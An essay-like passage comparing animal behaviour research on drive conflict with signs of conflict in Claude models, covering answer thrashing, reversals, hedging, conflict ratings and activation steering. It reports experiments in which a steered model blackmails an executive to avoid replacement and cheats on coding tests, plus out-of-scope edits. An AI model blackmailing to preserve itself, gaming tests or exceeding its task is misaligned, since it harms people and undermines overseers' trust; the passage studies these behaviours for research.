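Ethologists infer that a tern is in conflict partly from what it does besides brooding and fleeing. A language model produces only text and tool calls, so any signs of conflict have to be found there. A model may go back and forth between two answers, hedge, do half of what the user asked, avoid choosing, or do work nobody requested. Two opposed goals could cause any of these behaviours, but so could other things, and the cause is usually unknown. The exception is answer thrashing, Anthropic's term for when a model works out one answer, keeps writing another and comments on the mismatch. Researchers have traced part of its cause.

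### 24 or 48

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) includes an example from the model's training. The model had to find the area of a triangle. It reached the equation −½S = −12, which makes the area 24, and then wrote that the area was 48. It repeatedly corrected the mistake and then wrote 48 again. The model wrote that a demon had possessed it and, later, in capital letters, that its fingers were possessed. In its final answer, it multiplied both sides by −2, got 24, and wrote on the next line that the area was 48.

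Training had rewarded the model for the wrong answer, 48, because the problem was mislabeled. In this kind of training, software compares the model's answer with a stored label and rewards a match, which makes the same answer more likely next time. Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems with wrong labels.

Anthropic also traced the 48 back through the model's internal activity using an attribution graph, which maps how internal features contribute to an output. A feature is a pattern of activity that researchers label by what triggers it or what it makes the model write. The graph showed that a "say 48" feature was active while the model was still reading the problem, so the pull towards 48 began before the model had calculated anything. A second tool, which describes a model's activity in words, gave a similar result. It described the activity at one point in the problem statement as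 recognising a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48.

Two months later, Anthropic corrected part of this explanation in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Thrashing also occurred on things like variable names in code, so wrong labels were not always the cause. *Answer Thrashing*, a summary of the card's findings, describes a case in which the model tried to type "UseDefaultIfEmpty" but kept producing "UseFieldNameByDefault". Anthropic now thinks that memorised sequences can cause thrashing whether or not they are answers.

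Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurred in roughly 0.01% of Mythos Preview's training transcripts, about 70% less often than for Opus 4.6, which implies a rate of about 0.03% for Opus 4.6. The model usually recovers and gives the right answer, but occasionally it gives up and returns something like an empty list.

### A habit against a calculation

Answer thrashing is a conflict, but probably not between two goals. A goal shapes what a model does across varied situations, whereas the tendency to write 48 depends on recognising one problem. If a researcher changed the numbers so that the area was 30, the model might still write 48 because the wording was familiar, or it might write 30 without difficulty. Either way, 48 would not be an outcome that the model promotes elsewhere.

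A memorised sequence explains both why the model writes 48 and why it uses the wrong variable name. A goal of earning reward could explain the 48, but that goal should also favour working code, and a wrong variable name usually breaks the code.

Rats can show this kind of mismatch with only one drive active. In 1908, the psychologists Harvey Carr and John Watson shortened some alleys in a maze that their rats knew well, and the rats ran into the end walls. The rats were running for food, and they had learned the sequence of movements so thoroughly that they continued it after the maze changed.

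Anthropic developed safeguards for Claude Mythos 5 that altered the model's capabilities while it was running. Early prototypes of these safeguards made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, and the resulting behaviour resembled answer thrashing. Anthropic then monitored signs of distress, and the version it launched did not increase them. The interference in the prototypes came from a modification that engineers had added, so a model can behave this way even when what disrupts its output isn't a goal.

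Thrashing does resemble a severe conflict between drives in one way, because both sides have to be strong. If the calculation had been too hard for the model, it would probably have written 48 and moved on. Counting thrashing episodes therefore underestimates how many wrong answers a model has memorised, much as counting fights at a border would miss the territories where one fish had already given way.

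Anthropic also averaged the activity of emotion vectors over 40 episodes of thrashing. Vectors for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose sharply when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high while it thrashed, and returned to normal when it recovered. Vectors for "safe", "content" and "calm" did the reverse. These averages are better evidence than the same card's two selected sessions of repeated failure.

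The timing suggests that the rise is a reaction to the mistake. A tern preens while its urges to brood and to flee are still in conflict. If thrashing worked the same way, some of the rise should come before the first wrong word. As in the sessions of repeated failure, the vectors may also be responding to the model's own angry text.

Researchers also can't work backward from these internal signs to find thrashing. In Opus 4.6, a feature for panic and anxiety was active during thrashing, but Anthropic also found it in many long stretches of reasoning with no expressed distress. It was active in about 0.5% of training episodes. If thrashing occurred in 0.03% of episodes, and the feature was active in all of them, about 14 out of 15 episodes with the feature active would still not involve thrashing.

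### Thirty changes of mind

A reversal occurs when a model commits to an answer in its reasoning trace and then changes it. In its system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic reports how often training transcripts contained at least ten reversals. In one transcript, the model found two defensible answers to a probability problem, 1/3 and 2/5. It switched answers 30 times before settling on one, and at one point put the odds at "50-50".

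This transcript resembles the triangle one, with the same exclamations and the same switching between two numbers, but the cause is different. The model's reasoning about the triangle always favoured 24. Here it found arguments for both answers, so the reversals are more like those of a chaffinch flying towards an owl and away again. But the model was uncertain about what the problem meant, and clearer wording would presumably have ended the reversals, so this is a case of factual uncertainty. Neither transcript involves a goal conflict.

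The threshold of ten also makes models look more different than they are. For Opus 5, the share of transcripts with ten or more reversals never exceeded 4%, while for Claude Opus 4.8 it exceeded 10% early in this stage of training. Suppose that a model that has just settled on an answer always has the same chance, r, of reversing it later. Its chance of making at least ten reversals is then

r^10

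Increasing r from about 0.72 to about 0.79 raises the rate from 4% to 10%, so a small difference in how readily a model reopens a question can more than double the number of transcripts that cross the threshold.

Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1's responses were three to five times as likely to express distress when they contained repeated reversals. It estimates that broken or impossible tasks caused only about 1% of the distress, and that the rest arose on tasks that were hard to do or hard to check. Difficulty could easily produce both reversals and distress without any conflict between goals.

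Uncertainty and frustration can also occur separately. During training, Opus 4.8 was prone to long, anxious uncertainty, while Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 wasn't unusually uncertain but had many more bursts of frustration. A single "conflict score" that added the two together would hide this difference, which is the same objection Hinde made to unitary drives.

Long deliberation may not be a sign of hesitation. Anthropic describes cases in which Mythos 5.1 reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action, although a readout of its internal activity suggested that it had settled on the action before it began reasoning. The readout could be wrong. But if it is right, an observer who measured hesitation by the length of the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the model was hesitating.

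### Hedging and not answering

A hedged answer is like a compromise posture if it contains parts of what each goal would produce alone. For example, telling a friend that their terrible poem "wasn't amazing" is partly honest and partly kind. Many hedged answers don't combine goals in this way.

Anthropic interviewed Claude Mythos 5 about its own circumstances, running about 40 interviews for each of 41 opening questions. In 99% of responses, the model wrote that it couldn't tell accurate self-perception from pattern-completion that imitates it. The other models tested each hedged about the reliability of introspection in at least 83% of responses. Because these hedges are so common, they can't show which questions involve a conflict.

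The hedges may also come more directly from training. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to an output. These often led to data about the model's character, particularly data about uncertainty over consciousness. Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants the model to have, calls the model's moral status uncertain, so a model that repeats this may simply have learned it. Some of the phrasing was formulaic, since Opus 4.6 began 54% of its answers to questions about its circumstances with "This is a question I".

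A lack of hedging is no more reliable. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure about.

Sometimes a model avoids choosing. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* discusses a standard test of social bias in which some questions can be answered from the text and others can't. Across recent versions, accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 88% to 81% to 72%. When Opus 4.8 gets one of these wrong, it almost always picks "cannot be determined". A conflict between answering correctly and avoiding a stereotype is a plausible cause, but it is equally plausible that training has taught the model to pick that option whenever a question looks like a bias test.

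To find out whether the non-answers come from a goal of avoiding stereotypes or a habit of choosing one option, a researcher could first replace the social groups with two people who differ only in the colour of their coats. If the non-answers continue, stereotypes are not causing them. If they disappear, the researcher could put the groups back but ask the question in the middle of an ordinary task, without the three fixed options. The goal should still affect the answer there, while the habit should have much less effect.

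Agents also fail to choose for reasons other than conflict. In most of the mailbox runs, for example, the agent never reached the choice.

### Extra work and reluctant work

In language models, the equivalent of displacement activities might be work unrelated to the task. On FrontierCode, Cognition's test of 150 programming tasks, models lose points for changes outside the scope of the request. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 scored best at medium effort and worse at higher effort, because it began to reorganise or tidy code it hadn't been asked to touch. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 also added comments in neighbouring files and edited documentation pages at high effort. The earlier Claude Fable 5 kept more of its changes within the request, and its score continued to rise with effort.

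Calling this displacement would require evidence that two goals were inhibiting each other, as in the disinhibition account of preening, and the programming tasks provide none. The extra edits increased with the effort setting, and for Opus 5 a brief instruction to stay within the task restored performance on most of the affected tasks. Rowell's chaffinches are a better comparison because they wiped their bills when they had a pause and something sticky to remove. Similarly, a high effort setting gives a model the opportunity to make extra edits, and untidy code gives it a cue.

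A researcher could test for displacement by changing only the conflict and keeping the effort setting and the untidy code the same. In one version, the agent could finish its task without breaking any rule. In the other, it would have to break a rule by opening private records. If the agent tidied more in the second version, the blocked task would be part of the cause. A third version, in which a missing password blocked the task, would show whether an obstacle without a conflict has the same effect.

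Partial compliance is harder to recognise, because a model may also leave a job half-finished if it lacks the ability or misreads the request. The most informative result concerns a task that a model did in full. Eleos AI Research, which studies the possible welfare of AI systems, examined two early versions of Mythos Preview for Anthropic. One version had named "corporate positivity-speak" as something it was reluctant to write, but wrote it without protest when told to. When Eleos added that the user didn't care whether the work got done, the model declined many of these tasks, but not other mundane ones.

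The researchers removed one side of a possible conflict, the user's wishes, and a tendency against the task then determined the outcome. The comparison with other mundane tasks matters because, without it, the result could simply mean that the model skips any job nobody wants. The summary gives no rates, so the size of the effect is unclear. But an observer who read only the original, cheerful text would have seen no hesitation, so opposed tendencies can exist without any visible sign.

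### Different answers on repeated runs

A model may also give different answers when asked the same question again. Anthropic reported an 8% flip rate for Mythos Preview, but that is an average, so it doesn't show how many questions were close to evenly split. Every question might have produced the minority answer 8% of the time, or about a fifth of them might have been evenly split while the rest never varied. Only in the second case would some questions be good candidates for conflict.

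An evenly balanced question may still involve no conflict, for the same reason that a logit margin near zero may not indicate one. An animal's alternation is also a poor match for differences between runs of a model. A chaffinch goes back and forth within one encounter, and each move starts from where the last one left it, while separate runs start afresh and can't affect one another.

### Scoring internal conflict

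Anthropic has another model rate whole conversations for "internal conflict" rather than look for one sign. Anthropic defines this as evidence of tension between incompatible beliefs, drives or values. The ratings come from automated audits, in which an investigator model tests the target model in many scenarios.

| System card | Investigations per model | Result for internal conflict |
|---|---|---|
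| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 2,400 | lower than Opus 4.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 2,300 | lower than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 3,200 | lower than Opus 4.8 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | about 4,150 | higher than Opus 5 |

With thousands of investigations, these averages are precise. If ratings within a model typically vary by one point on the ten-point scale, the average of 2,400 has a standard error of only 0.02. But a precise average can still be a poor measure of conflict, and the precision can make trivial differences look important. In the most recent of these cards, Anthropic says its welfare ratings, including this one, did not vary meaningfully between models.

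The definition is also too broad for detecting goal conflicts. Incompatible beliefs would include the probability problem with two defensible answers, so factual uncertainty and opposed goals could produce the same score. The scenarios are also varied, and a model could score low because it had few conflicts, resolved them quickly, or had learned not to write about them.

In *Opus 4.7 Part 3 Model Welfare*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Claude Opus 4.7 answered welfare questions as if it had learned in training how to answer them. He warns against testing and optimising for the welfare a model expresses. If training discourages expressions of tension, ratings based on those expressions will fall even if the underlying conflicts stay the same.

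A second rater could help, but only if both rate the same conversations. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used both Mythos Preview itself and a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training as investigators. Each apparently ran and scored its own investigations. This guards against relying on one investigator's style, but it doesn't measure whether two raters would find conflict in the same text.

### A test of psychological defences

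The same card describes a test for defences that an outside psychiatrist designed. Defences, which psychodynamic therapists look for, are ways of keeping an uncomfortable feeling or conflict out of mind. The psychiatrist wrote 400 emotionally charged prompts meant to provoke eight kinds of defence, and 75 control prompts that involved no possible conflict. Each called for a single response, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the responses using a clinical rubric.

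The scorer found a defence in 15% of responses from Claude Opus 4, 11% from Opus 4.1, 4% each from Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and 2% from Mythos Preview. The fall from 15% is far too large to be chance. If each prompt ran once, the last drop, from 4% to 2%, is from about 19 responses to about 10, which could be chance.

One of the eight defences is displacement in the Freudian sense, which means directing a feeling at a safer target, as when an employee who is angry with a boss shouts at a child instead. An ethologist would call that a redirected act, so the test provides no evidence about whether language models have displacement activities in the ethologists' sense.

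The most common defence was intellectualisation, which means thinking excessively in place of feeling something uncomfortable. Developers train models to think through problems at length, so some long, analytical answers would probably get this label even without a conflict. The 75 control prompts could show how often that happens, but Anthropic reports no separate rate for them. If the scorer also found defences in 2% of the control responses, Mythos Preview's result would show no sign of conflict.

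### When models disagree with one another

Jifan Zhang and colleagues looked for conflicts in the written principles that developers use to train models. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), they generated many requests that each set two legitimate values against each other, such as business success and fairness, and gave them to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They scored how strongly each answer favoured each value and found more than 70,000 cases in which the models diverged significantly.

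Disagreement between models was a good indicator of problems in the principles. Some principles contradicted one another, and others were vague enough to allow several readings. Where a document is clear about a case, models trained on it should tend to agree. Someone revising the document can therefore easily find passages that need work by looking at where the models disagree.

It doesn't follow that any of the twelve models was in conflict. Suppose that a request has two possible answers, A and B, and that p is a model's chance of giving A. The variation across all the answers divides into two parts:

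total variance = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p between models

If six models always answer A and six always answer B, the first part is 0 and the second is 0.25. If all twelve are evenly split, the first part is 0.25 and the second is 0. Taking one answer from each model would give about six As and six Bs in both cases, even though every model in the first case has a firm preference. Similarly, two sticklebacks can fight over a territory without either showing signs of internal conflict, such as hesitating before it attacks.

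Agreement between models does not rule out conflict within them either. If all twelve models gave the same cautious answer, each might still have chosen it by a narrow margin. A researcher has to run each model many times to separate variation within models from variation between them, and even then the variation within a model only shows which choices were close. Requests on which the models disagree are a sensible place to start looking for conflicts within each one.

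### What would make a sign trustworthy

Ethologists had trouble with displacement activities because each observer decided which acts were irrelevant. They can avoid this by using an ethogram, a written catalogue that describes each behaviour closely enough for someone else to recognise it. In an ethogram for language models, "the model seems torn" would be too vague, but "the model commits to an answer and then changes it, at least ten times" could be included if the catalogue also explained what counts as committing.

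Two raters should then apply the catalogue to the same transcripts without seeing each other's labels. For rare behaviours, the percentage on which they agree is misleading. Suppose that two raters each flag 10 of 1,000 transcripts and agree on 99% of the total. They have flagged only five transcripts in common, and each has flagged five that the other did not. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

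κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is 0.01² + 0.99², or about 98%, so κ is about 0.5. That is only moderate agreement, despite the 99%.

A sign also needs a base rate from tasks without a conflict, matched for length and difficulty. Finally, it should be most common near the indifference point, where the two goals are most evenly matched. The system cards meet these requirements only in part:

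| Sign or score | Written definition | Agreement between raters | Rate in conflict-free tasks | Peak near the indifference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer thrashing | yes | not reported | not separated out | not tested |
| Ten or more reversals | yes | not reported | not separated out | not tested |
| Rating of internal conflict | one sentence | not reported | not reported | not tested |
| Psychological defences | clinical rubric | not reported | controls run, rate not reported | not tested |
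| Flip rate | yes, by calculation | not needed | not reported | true by definition |

The flip rate has to peak at the indifference point, because a model gives each answer half the time there. The peak is therefore no evidence that varied answers indicate conflict. A peak in reversals at the same point would be evidence that reversals indicate conflict, because a model could in principle make them just as often when one goal is much stronger.

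The experiment could use conflicts like the 252 that Jaipersaud and Creager built. The researcher would run each conflict many times with a reasoning trace and use the final answers to find the conflicts on which the model splits evenly. Raters would then count reversals in the traces without knowing which conflicts had split evenly. The experiment would need three comparison groups: conflicts in which one strong goal clearly wins, evenly split choices between two trivial outcomes, and factual questions on which the model is equally divided.

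Suppose, using invented numbers, that reversals occur in 30% of responses when two strong goals are balanced and in 8% when one clearly wins. If they also occur in 30% of responses to the factual questions, they are a sign of any close decision, and an observer can't use them to identify a goal conflict. If the rate is 10% for both the factual questions and the trivial choices, closeness alone doesn't explain the 30% rate, and the strength of the opposed goals is the most likely explanation.

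## What happens when a drive is strengthened directly in the brain or the network?

Fasting makes a rat hungrier, but it also makes the rat lose weight and can make it less anxious. Strengthening hunger alone would avoid these other effects. The Swiss physiologist Walter Hess came closer to this from about 1920, when he began passing weak electric currents into the brains of awake cats that could move almost freely. The nearest equivalent for a language model is steering with an activation vector.

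### Two electrodes in one hen

Erich von Holst and Ursula von Saint Paul used Hess's method on chickens. Von Holst (1962) reported in *Electrically Controlled Behavior* that electrodes in different brain regions could make a chicken perform most of its normal actions.

In papers published in 1960 and 1963, von Holst and von Saint Paul also stimulated two sites in the same hen. They found out what each current produced alone, then switched on both. The results included these:

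| Result | What the hen does | A similar case without electrodes |
|---|---|---|
| Blend | combines parts of both acts | a gull's threat posture, which mixes an advance with a retreat |
| Alternation | switches back and forth | a chaffinch flying towards an owl and away again |
| Suppression | performs one act and not the other | a fleeing tern that doesn't preen |
| New act | does something that neither current produces alone | possibly a stickleback's head-standing at a border |

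Ethologists had already seen these patterns in nature, but in these experiments the researchers knew which two acts were competing. Tinbergen and Moynihan could disagree about why gulls tear up grass because neither controlled the gulls' drives. If a hen tears at grass only when the currents for attack and flight are both on, there is much less room to disagree about the cause. The experimenter would still have to raise each current alone to rule out an effect of greater total stimulation.

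When a hen receives two currents and performs only the act linked to the stronger one, the weaker current may have strengthened a drive that was suppressed, or it may have had no effect that day. An experimenter can check by switching off the stronger current. If the hen immediately performs the other act, the weaker drive was probably active all along.

### Measuring one current against another

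With two currents, a researcher can run a titration without food or danger. Suppose one electrode makes a hen attack and the other makes it flee. The researcher fixes the flight current, then raises the attack current in steps until the hen attacks half the time. The earlier formula needs only one more term:

log-odds of attack = a + b_A × I_A − b_F × I_F

Here I_A and I_F are the attack and flight currents in microamperes (millionths of an ampere), and b_A and b_F measure how strongly each current affects the choice. With the invented values a = −1, b_A = 0.1 and b_F = 0.05, a flight current of 20 microamperes balances an attack current of 20, and a flight current of 100 balances an attack current of 60. Each extra microampere of attack current offsets two extra microamperes of flight current.

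That rate doesn't show that the hen is more inclined to attack than to flee, because the effect of a microampere depends on the electrode and the tissue around it. Warden's rankings similarly depended on how much food or water a rat got for each crossing.

The method is better for controlling how severe a conflict is. In the example, the hen is equally likely to attack or flee at both balanced settings, but both drives should be stronger at the second. Counting how often the hen preens at each setting would test the overflow and arousal theories of displacement against disinhibition.

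Electrical stimulation can also measure a drive that arises naturally. *Elektrische Hirnreizung ein neuroethologisches Verfahren*, a German chapter on brain stimulation, describes a herring gull that adopted a threat posture when a current of 40 microamperes was applied to a certain site in its brain. When the experimenter frightened the gull by moving a hand towards it, producing the same posture required 80 microamperes. The extra 40 microamperes is a measure of the gull's fear of the hand. The chapter interprets the increase as evidence that networks of nerve cells for incompatible acts inhibit each other.

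Researchers can measure how long a constant current takes to change an animal's behavior, rather than how much current is needed. Von Holst and von Saint Paul found a brain site where stimulation made hens sleep. A hen that was looking for food needed up to a minute of constant current before it sat down, but a drowsy hen needed much less time. The time was also shorter when earlier stimulation through the same electrode had made the hen drowsy.

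Earlier stimulation can distort a titration, in which a researcher raises the current step by step. David Harwood and David Vowles of Oxford used brain stimulation to make doves threaten or show fear, then measured every two minutes how much current would bring the behaviour back. At some brain sites the current needed fell for about ten minutes and took another ten to recover, while at others it rose and then fell. The sight of a spider had similar after-effects. If a researcher raised the current every two minutes, the bird's threshold would be changing between steps, so it would be better to use the currents in random order with long breaks.

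### Did the current produce a drive or a movement?

Electrically stimulating one part of a cat's motor cortex made it lift a leg in more than a thousand trials, but that isn't a reason to infer a drive to lift legs. Stimulating the middle of the thalamus, deeper in the brain, made the same cat grow calm, look around for a place to nap, lie down, curl up and sleep. The cat had to adapt its actions to the room, which is good evidence that the current had changed what it was inclined to do.

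How quickly a behavior follows stimulation is another clue. When one site in the front of the hypothalamus region is stimulated, doves coo within five to ten seconds as part of courtship. Stimulating a site in the midbrain makes them coo within a quarter of a second but without courting, so that site is probably closer to the machinery that makes the sound.

Observers can still mistake purposeful movements for forced ones. During stimulation in brain surgery, one patient made wild movements with the right arm that looked forced. When asked about them, the patient described trying to catch a butterfly, an aim that only the patient could report.

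Changing an animal's hunger can help test whether brain stimulation acts on a drive or directly on movement. An electric current at one brain site made a herring gull trample the mud with its feet, which gulls do to bring up small prey. After the gull had eaten, even a very strong current couldn't produce the trampling, which suggests that the current had been acting on foraging, not directly on the legs.

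But the strong current made the fed gull spin on the spot. Sites for different movements can lie a tenth of a millimetre apart, and a strong current spreads to neighbouring sites. Very strong currents cause seizures. So the researcher can't keep raising the current until the animal switches, and some indifference points can't be measured.

### Switching on hunger with light

Modern researchers avoid much of this spread by making one type of neuron sensitive to light, then shining light on it through a thin fibre. They often target the hunger neurons in mice, called AgRP neurons after a protein they make. These neurons become more active when a mouse goes without food, and stimulating them makes a well-fed mouse eat.

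Jikomes, Ramesh and colleagues (2016), in *Preemptive Stimulation of AgRP Neurons in Fed Mice Enables Conditioned Food Seeking*, used AgRP neurons to set hunger against fear. They trained mice to recognise images that signalled food, which the mice could work for, and images that warned of a shock, which they could avoid by moving onto a safety platform. Mice on restricted food worked for food but mostly failed to avoid the shocks. After they had eaten, they did the opposite.

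The researchers then used light to stimulate the hunger neurons of fed mice. The mice still didn't work for food when the stimulation began in the arena, where the threat was already present, but they did when it began earlier, in the home cage. Jikomes and colleagues suggest that the drive that becomes active first has an advantage.

This fits Richman and colleagues' picture of a brain state resting in one of two hollows. A mouse that arrives hungry starts in the food hollow, and the threat has to push it out. A titration could therefore give two different results, depending on whether the researcher raises the stimulation from zero or lowers it from the maximum.

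An early start may matter simply because hunger takes time to build up. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* describes hunger that lasts for tens of minutes after brief stimulation and depends on the signalling molecule neuropeptide Y. The researchers stimulated the neurons for 5 to 60 minutes and measured how much the mice then ate, which gives a dose-response curve for hunger. To isolate the effect of order in a test like the one with the shocks, every mouse would need the same number of minutes of light stimulation before its first choice.

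The lasting hunger also helps to rule out forced movement. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, fed mice pressed a lever for food after the light stimulating their hunger neurons had been turned off. If the light had merely moved the jaw or paw, its effect would have ended when it went off.

Hunger neurons can also weaken the response to pain. Betley's team had found that hungry mice licked an inflamed paw less than controls did, and activating these neurons directly had the same effect. Activating only those that connect to the parabrachial nucleus, a hindbrain region that relays pain signals, reduced licking as much as hunger or a painkiller did. Conversely, when Phua, Tan and colleagues (2021) activated pain-related neurons in the same nucleus, mice ate less often and worked less for food (*A distinct parabrachial–to–lateral hypothalamus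 circuit for motivational suppression of feeding by nociception*).

A modern version of the two-electrode experiment activates neurons that drive eating and neurons that suppress it at the same time. According to Williams College's *Students in Professor Carter's Lab Publish in Journal of Neuroscience*, stimulating hunger neurons made mice eat more even while a group of appetite-suppressing neurons was also being activated. In other tests, the stimulation overcame the effects of two satiety hormones and of a salt that upsets the stomach, but not those of a bacterial toxin. This failure suggests that the stimulation didn't simply force the mice to chew, since that should have worked against the toxin too, unless the mice were too ill to move.

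In *A state-dependent neural circuit resolves approach-avoidance conflict*, Bodas, Demirci and colleagues (2026) traced the competition from cell to cell in fruit flies. Starved flies crossed an electric barrier more readily, but only if they could smell food. Cells that signal hunger connect to cells that also receive the food odour signal, and these reduce the activity of a third group that responds to shock. So part of the apparent increase in approach to food is a weaker response to shock. In Miller's terms, hunger lowers v₀ as well as raising a₀.

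### How steering works

To make an activation vector, a researcher collects two sets of texts that differ in one concept, such as stories about desperate characters and stories about other characters. The researcher records the language model's internal activity as it reads each text, averages it within each set, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = average activity with the concept − average activity without it

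Suppose the activity consisted of only three numbers, which averaged (2, 5, 1) for the desperate stories and (2, 1, 1) for the rest. The difference is (0, 4, 0), so the vector points along the second number. Real models use thousands of numbers for each token, and the difference is usually spread across many of them.

The researcher then chooses where to add the vector. A model processes each token in a series of stages called layers, and every layer adds its results to a running list of numbers known as the residual stream. Adding a vector changes this list:

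new activity = old activity + s × L × v

Here v is scaled to length 1, L is the typical length of the activity at that layer, and s is the steering strength. If L is 10 and s is 0.05, steering adds 0.5 to the second number in the example. A negative s subtracts the concept.

The effect of a steering vector depends on the layer where it is applied. In early layers, a user's message about "not feeling" an emotion produces nearly the same activity as a message about feeling it. The "not" affects the activity in later layers, so a researcher who wants to change a model's response to a situation has to steer in the middle or later layers.

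The last step is to run the same task many times at each steering strength, including zero, and plot how often the model takes each action. This produces a dose-response curve with its own indifference point. Steering has an advantage over an electrode because the researcher can apply exactly the same dose to a fresh copy of the model each time, without habituation or after-effects.

### Desperation and calm in Claude Sonnet 4.5

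In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic applied this method to 171 emotion words. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 one-paragraph stories for each word, 12 on each of 100 topics. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the model's activity from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should have been clear, and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They also removed the main patterns of activity found in emotionally neutral text to reduce unrelated content in the vectors.

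The vectors responded to more than emotional words. When a user wrote that they had taken Tylenol and felt great, changing the stated dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams raised the reading for "terrified" in the later layers. The user's tone was cheerful in both versions, so the vector must have been responding to the danger.

The researchers first tested whether steering could change preferences. They asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, steering on the words that described half of the activities, and scored the activities on the Elo scale used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. If the model had been evenly split between two activities, it would now choose the steered one about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". This is like using an electrode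 to make one side of a titration more or less attractive. The steering was strong, though, with the added vector half the usual size of the model's internal activity.

They then turned to harmful acts. In a version of the blackmail test by Lynch and colleagues, the model played an email agent that was about to be replaced and learned that the executive responsible was having an affair. The final version of Sonnet 4.5 recognised the scenario as a test too often to be useful, so the researchers used an earlier snapshot. For cheating, they used programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. In one, the model had to add up a list of numbers impossibly fast, but it could cheat with a formula that happened to work for the lists in the tests. These are the results at a strength of 0.05:

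| Behaviour and vector | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail, "desperate" | 0% | 22% | 72% |
| Blackmail, "calm" | 66% | 22% | 0% |
| Cheating on the list task, "desperate" | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Cheating on the list task, "calm" | 100% | 30% | 0% |

Across seven such programming tasks, the cheating rate rose from about 5% to about 70% as the strength of "desperate" increased from −0.1 to 0.1. Increasing "calm" over the same range lowered the rate from about 65% to about 10%.

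The blackmail rates allow a rough estimate of the indifference point, the strength at which the model would blackmail half the time. A strength of 0.05 raised the rate from 22% to 72%, which in log-odds is a rise from −1.27 to 0.94, or about 2.2. If log-odds change linearly with strength, the indifference point is about 0.029. The same line predicts a rate of 3% at −0.05, close to the 0% observed. For "calm", the indifference point would be about −0.033. So a change equal to 3% of the model's usual activity could be enough to move it from mostly refraining to blackmailing half the time.

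Measuring only blackmail can mislead, because with other vectors its rate fell while the harm kept increasing. Blackmail peaked at a strength of about 0.025 for the "angry" vector, then declined. At the highest strengths, the model told the whole company about the affair, which left nothing to blackmail the executive with. Subtracting the "calm" vector at full strength often had the same result.

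Steering with "desperate" also made the model cheat, but its text stayed even in tone and presented the formula as an insight. When the researchers subtracted "calm" instead, the output included "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and a question about whether it was supposed to cheat. Both changes led the model to cheat, but an observer looking for agitation in the text would have noticed only the second.

### What did the desperate vector change?

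The experiments show that steering caused the extra blackmail, but not how it did so. Desperation may strengthen the goal of avoiding replacement, weaken the goal of avoiding harm, or make the model overlook its other options. The blackmail rate depends on the balance between these factors, just as a rat's stopping point depends on the difference between hunger and fear.

A researcher could tell the explanations apart by removing one side of the conflict. In one test, the agent can prevent its replacement by sending an honest email to the board, and a stronger goal of avoiding replacement should make it send that email more often. In another, the agent can do harm but gains nothing from it, and a weaker goal of avoiding harm should make it do harm more often. If a desperate model shows neither increase, it has probably lost track of its options.

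The vector may also represent more than desperation. Desperate characters in stories often face deadlines and take drastic action, so a vector averaged from 1,200 such stories may include time pressure and drastic action as well. Sofroniew and colleagues reduced this problem by removing patterns found in neutral text, and they got similar results with vectors made from dialogues instead of stories. But desperate people in dialogues also have deadlines. A better contrast would include desperate characters who do nothing and calm characters who take drastic action. If a vector for desperation alone still increased blackmail, the label "desperation" would be much better justified.

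*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects more broadly that human emotions have variable signatures in the brain, unlike the consistent vectors in Claude. It adds that human emotions reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation, whereas the vectors only modulate output. This is a good reason not to equate the "desperate" vector with desperation in people. It matters less for measuring a goal conflict, because a vector can still shift a choice by a known amount even if its name is unsuitable.

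Steering can also damage a model's output in general, just as a strong current causes seizures in an animal. Adding and subtracting the same vector had opposite effects, which general damage wouldn't produce. But the "happy" and "sad" vectors both reduced blackmail, and damage could be the cause there, because blackmail takes planning. It would help to test a random vector of the same length, which disturbs the activity without adding the concept. It would also help to give the steered model unrelated arithmetic or reading questions. If its accuracy drops at a strength of 0.1 but not at 0.05, only the results up to 0.05 are useful for titration.

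A vector that only makes certain words more likely is the equivalent of a forced movement. The "desperate" vector does directly raise the scores of tokens such as "urgent" and "bankrupt", but that can't easily explain why the model wrote a formula for adding up lists, in calm prose. A stricter test could follow the experiment in which mice pressed a lever after the light had gone off. A researcher would steer the model only while it reads the scenario and stop before it writes. The model stores intermediate results for the tokens it has read and can use them later. If the effect outlasted the steering, that would show that the vector had changed how the model processed the scenario.

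### Steering two goals at once

In the blackmail and cheating experiments, Sofroniew and colleagues changed one vector at a time and let the scenario provide the opposing considerations. This closely resembles the experiment with the frightened gull, in which an electrode produced one tendency and a hand produced the other. A counterpart to the two-electrode experiments would need two vectors for two separate goals, each tested alone and then both together.

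Suppose the goals are finishing a task and protecting private records. A researcher could steer the agent with a vector for each goal, over a grid of strengths, and plot where it opens the records half the time. The plot would show how much of one vector offsets a given amount of the other. The researcher could also record whether the agent opens only some of the records, repeatedly reverses its decision, or asks a person, since these behaviors might appear even if neither vector produces them alone.

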